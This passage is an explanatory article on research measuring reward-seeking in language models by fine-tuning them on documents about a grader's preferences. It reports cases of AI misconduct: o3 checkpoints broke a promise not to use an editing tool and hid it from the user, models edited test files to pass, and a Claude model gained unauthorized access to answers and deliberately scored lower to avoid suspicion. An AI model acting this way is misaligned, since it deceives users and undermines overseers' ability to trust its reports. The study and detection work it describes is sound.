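
The researchers measured three choices of coding style: comprehensions or loops, double or single quotation marks, and catching errors or letting the program fail. They tested conflicts between the grader and users, OpenAI's leadership, and a fictional EU law. They expected the law to matter least to a model writing code. They also tested conflicts among these other authorities.

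### Models trained to please a known authority

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained one version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to please graders, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each version's gaps favoured the authority it was trained to please. When the grader was set against users, for example, the version trained to please graders had a gap of 81 points in the grader's favour.

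The version trained to please users did less well, with an average gap that slightly favoured the grader over users on three other coding evaluations. The researchers attribute this to that version's training, noting that the original model already leaned towards the grader and that the training did move the gap towards users on all four evaluations. This is plausible, but it means the sign of a gap does not reliably show whom a model is trying to please. Comparing the gaps of two versions of the same model is more reliable, because both versions read the same documents and any bias in the documents affects both.

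In a memory test, the version trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law preferred comprehensions and the leadership preferred loops. It then correctly named EU law's preference only 27% of the time, though it was always correct when the researchers left out the documents about the leadership. When the researchers repeated the test, it recalled both preferences and still gave the leadership's in 18% of its answers. This complicates the interpretation, because a gap can arise either when a model recalls one authority's preference more readily or when it recalls both and chooses between them.

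### Four snapshots of o3

The researchers then studied four checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at different points in training. These came from a reinforcement learning run that trained OpenAI's o3 for capability, without safety training. The researchers fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of six pairs of authorities, three styles and two directions.

They tested the copies on 14 coding evaluations. Ten of these put the programming task in a dilemma, such as whether to disable a system that monitors the AI, but the researchers scored only the style of the code. Averaged over all 14, the gap in the grader's favour generally grew during training, whichever authority opposed the grader. Gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little.

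For each pairing, Højmark and colleagues estimated the probability that the average gap was larger at the last checkpoint than at the first. This probability rounded to 1.000 for all three pairings with the grader and ranged from 0.623 to 0.980 for the others. These estimates account for the limited number of programs sampled, but not for variation between fine-tuning runs, because the researchers fine-tuned only one copy for each setting. When they repeated one setting five times on a smaller model, the final rates ranged from 82% to 86%, although any two runs shared more than 80% of their documents. The 14 evaluations also tested the same fine-tuned copies, so they are not independent confirmations.

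The trend was less clear in some settings. On an evaluation built around ethical dilemmas, the probability that the gap between grader and users had grown was only 0.171, so it had more likely shrunk. On a set of practice exercises with tools, that probability ranged from 0.598 to 0.806 across the three grader pairings. The researchers don't know why, but one possibility they suggest is that models recalled the documents less often in these settings.

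Better recall might also explain some of the overall rise, since later checkpoints mentioned the documents' claims more often in their written reasoning. The researchers checked this by counting only programs whose reasoning recalled a preference correctly. The average gap still grew, with a probability of at least 0.997 for each grader pairing. But on each of the ten added evaluations, this filter kept at most 1.1% of the first checkpoint's programs, and none on several.

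When the checkpoints' reasoning mentioned a preference from the documents, it was almost always the grader's. In one example, a late checkpoint recalled that the grader liked single quotation marks and used them, without mentioning that OpenAI's leadership preferred double ones. The style results are therefore better evidence that the model thought of the grader more readily as training went on, and that this affected what it wrote, than that it knowingly sided with the grader against its developers. That growing influence of the grader is much of what Turner's critics predicted.

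Two other explanations remain possible. As a model gets better at programming, it may come to associate code more with graders than with users or executives. Setting the grader against Python's official style guide would test this, but the researchers haven't run that test. The model might also defer to the grader as part of OpenAI. Some versions of gpt-oss-120b gave OpenAI's grader a high priority because they had learned to rank OpenAI's policies above users' requests. Tests that set the grader against OpenAI's leadership make this explanation less likely, but they don't rule it out, because a model may well treat the grader as the more reliable guide to what OpenAI wants.

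### A promise not to use the editing tool

A model loses nothing by following a grader's preference about quotation marks, so Højmark and colleagues also tested a choice with higher stakes. A model had to write a program but needed a supervisor's permission to use the file-editing tool. To get permission, it had to promise never to use the tool. It could then finish the task only by breaking its promise.

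Some copies first read that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. Others read the reverse. The table shows how often they broke the promise, with each rate based on about 300 attempts. The last column converts the rates into log-odds gaps.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing | Difference | Log-odds gap |
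|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points | 4.2 |

A model that followed its leadership would have shown the opposite pattern. The same contrast appeared in a second test, where the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator. The gap was again small at the early checkpoint and large at the late one.

The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any documents, so reading that the grader rewards finishing made little difference. Reading that the grader rewards honesty nearly stopped the promise-breaking. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original rate. The researchers suspect that reading so much text about honesty made the model more honest, whatever it believed about the grader.

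In one transcript, the late checkpoint recalls that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure, and it considers reporting that it can't finish. It then reasons that the grader runs unit tests, which would fail. It makes the promise and uses the tool anyway, without telling the user. The researchers chose this transcript because it was striking, so it doesn't show how often the model reasoned this way, but the 78-point difference doesn't depend on it.

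The result is strong evidence of reward-seeking on this task. It falls outside Turner's criteria because the model expected to earn its reward by finishing the task and didn't tamper with the grading. It also doesn't show whether the model wanted approval for its own sake, since a model that sought approval only to avoid being retrained should have broken the promise just as readily. The documents changed what the models believed the grader rewards, but contained no information about what else a high score might bring.

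### Models that had learned to cheat

Højmark and colleagues tested two models that Redwood Research had trained independently, which let them partly distinguish a wish for a high score from a habit of cheating. Redwood had used reinforcement learning on programming tasks, rewarding solutions that passed unit tests without checking how they passed, and both models had learned to edit the test files.

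One model was a version of gpt-oss-120b, and the other was a version of Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The researchers used the same documents as before, which never mention editing tests. A habit of editing tests would not by itself lead a model to change how it builds lists when it reads about a grader's preferences.

| Average gap in the grader's favour, comprehensions or loops | Original model | Trained to cheat |
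|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

These figures come from short Python tasks. The cheating models usually had larger gaps on the other evaluations and styles too. The results for Kimi K2.5 on the promise task were too uncertain to show this, partly because it almost never wrote code to catch errors. Redwood separately reported that gpt-oss-120b picked up reward-seeking faster than Kimi K2.5 and wrote about it more explicitly, which agrees with the difference in the table.

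Rewarding cheating apparently strengthened something more general than cheating, at least in gpt-oss-120b. This fits Christiano's argument that computations about the grader gain an advantage when completing the task and earning reward require different behaviour. The result is less informative about training with accurate graders, which don't reward cheating. The experiments on the Redwood models and the o3 checkpoints don't test whether more diverse training favours reward-seeking, because nobody varied the diversity of the training.

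The original gpt-oss-120b already had a gap of 33 points. A commenter on Højmark and colleagues' post pointed out that this model had been through safety training, unlike the o3 checkpoints. Safety training evidently doesn't always remove a preference for the grader. The comparison doesn't show whether the training reduced that preference, since the researchers didn't test a version of gpt-oss-120b from before it.

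When the researchers simply asked the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b which style an authority preferred, it gave no usable answer in 23 of 96 attempts. It often tried to look the answer up, for example in a code repository, although it had neither a repository nor a search tool. The researchers interpret this as the same search for information about the grader that its training had rewarded. Since searching couldn't help, the behavior looks more like a habit than a plan.

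### Why the researchers didn't just tell the models

Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would take much less compute than fine-tuning dozens of copies. Højmark and colleagues tried it, and both the early and late o3 checkpoints shifted towards the grader's preference. But the gaps between the grader and users, and between the grader and leadership, did not consistently grow with training. When the preferences appeared in the user's message, the gap with users rose from 56 to 69 points, while the gap with leadership went from 50 to 48. When they appeared in the system or developer instructions, the early checkpoint had the larger gaps.

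The researchers attribute this mainly to metagaming, which is reasoning about oversight or feedback from outside the scenario in the prompt. A model that suspects a test may try to give the answer it thinks the testers want. GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model, wrote in one transcript, "maybe this is trap to see if model chooses grading over OpenAI?" Adding a short label suggesting that the task contained a subtle bug also reversed GPT-5.5's gaps, from 19 and 40 points in the grader's favour to 9 and 5 points against it.

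That instability is a good reason to distrust preferences stated in a prompt. The researchers also favour the fine-tuning method because it found the growth in reward-seeking that they expected during training, but this is a weaker reason. Both methods correctly identified planted preferences, so those checks don't settle which method to believe when they disagree about o3. The late checkpoint was also worse at following instructions in general, which would shrink its gaps in the prompt experiments even if its reward-seeking had grown. This makes the fine-tuning results more credible, but the disagreement is still a reason for caution about the trend.

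Fine-tuning on documents also has problems. The researchers had to revise the documents and the training recipe many times to get reliable results. If the method found no gap in a new model, they couldn't easily tell whether the model ignored its grader or the documents had failed to change its behaviour. Jose and Stastny had this last problem with their documents about hacking, although they checked the model's beliefs in eight ways, including debate and self-critique.

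More capable models might recognize that the documents are false. In about 80,000 samples, Højmark and colleagues found only one where a model wrote that the information about the grader might be a red herring, though a model could have doubts without writing them down. In the comments on their post, one of the researchers said that training on fake documents may not work on future models with a more coherent picture of the world. The researcher also thought developers could probably train current models to notice false facts.

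The findings also come mostly from short programming tasks, and the evidence that the effect grows during training comes from one run of one model family. The researchers compared only a few authorities, so one they didn't test, such as OpenAI's published rules for its models, might influence the models more than the grader does.

### What models write about grading

Researchers have also looked for reward-seeking in models' written reasoning. According to Højmark and colleagues, 2025 work by Schoen and others found that some checkpoints from the same o3 run often searched for and read the grading script. A 2026 study by Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that metagaming increased over that run. It also found that models' written reasoning often doesn't match what they then do, which is the main reason for measuring behaviour instead.

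On evaluations designed to bring out reward-seeking, the early and late o3 checkpoints wrote about their grader in 30–32% of transcripts and took a final action aimed at the grader in 39–42%. Because the action rate is higher, a monitor that read only the reasoning would probably miss some cases. Neither rate rose clearly between the two checkpoints, although the gap that the researchers measured with documents did. They think metagaming obscured the increase, and they say the automated judge that labelled these transcripts was noisy. The flat rates could also mean that reward-seeking grew less than the document experiments suggest.

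Højmark and colleagues report similar reasoning in early training snapshots of Claude Opus 4.8, which speculated about what a grader would probably check, then adjusted their output to match. The finding comes from Anthropic's system card, which reports the company's tests of the model. *Anthropic Opus 4.8 Leaps Forward* says Anthropic took such reasoning as a sign that the model might prefer appearing to succeed over actually succeeding. *41 Days* reports that Anthropic called the tendency "concerning".

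The system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a case in which the model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The model gave up part of its score, so it wasn't simply trying to get the highest score possible. It might have been protecting its expected reward, if it thought that being caught would lower its reward more than a few errors would. Or it might have wanted to avoid detection for some other reason. Anthropic lists the case among instances of covering up wrongdoing.

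Awareness of grading may also make safety training less effective. According to Højmark and colleagues, Schoen and others (2025) found that training against scheming generalized significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders. A model that learns "this grader penalizes lying" may have little reason to be honest when it thinks nobody is grading.

### Probes and steering

A model can think about its grader without writing about it, so Anthropic's researchers also examined internal activity. They found signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader in about 5% of the reinforcement learning episodes they sampled, even where neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned grading.

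The system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, quoted in a comment on Højmark and colleagues' post, reports signs that the model was aware of a grader without mentioning it in writing. Anthropic used one tool to translate internal activity into ordinary language, then checked the results with probes, simple classifiers that detect a particular concept in that activity. This unwritten awareness was common in some training environments, especially programming environments that were easy to exploit. Usually the model seemed only to believe that someone would grade its work, but in some cases it seemed to be acting on purpose to satisfy the grader. A third tool, which breaks internal activity into many separate features, did not find grader awareness. Anthropic suggests that the concept may be too complex for this tool, or that its own method of interpreting the features was inadequate.

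A model can be aware of a grader without seeking reward, just as a student can know an exam is coming and still care about the subject. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) make this distinction in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They describe Anthropic's results as consistent with the trend in o3, but not as direct measurements of reward-seeking.

Anthropic also used steering, which adds or subtracts a pattern of activity inside a running model, to test whether this awareness affects what the model does. The researchers found three patterns associated with grader awareness by comparing the model's activity on contrasting prompts. When they subtracted these patterns in easily exploited environments, the model earned less reward and showed fewer of the habits that the researchers believed graders encouraged. Steering could have lowered reward just by damaging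 the model, but the drop in those particular habits makes it more likely that the model's representation of the grader had been helping it earn reward.

This supports the premise of Turner's critics that computations about the grader can help a model earn reward. Højmark and colleagues report that unwritten reasoning about graders also increased as Fable 5's training went on, as one would expect if training was strengthening it. But Anthropic steered the model while it was running rather than suppressing the pattern during training, so the experiment doesn't show how the model would have developed without the pattern.

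The habits that depended on this representation mostly concerned style and presentation. Steering against it produced no egregious increase in misaligned behaviour, so the model's good conduct in those tests didn't seem to depend on thinking about a grader. The late o3 checkpoint's honesty did depend on what it believed about its grader, but that checkpoint had received no safety training. Anthropic also found that the representation was less active in ordinary use than in the relevant training environments. When the researchers made those environments look more like ordinary use, some of the same coding habits changed considerably, although grader awareness fell modestly at most. The habits must therefore have causes besides the model's awareness of being graded.
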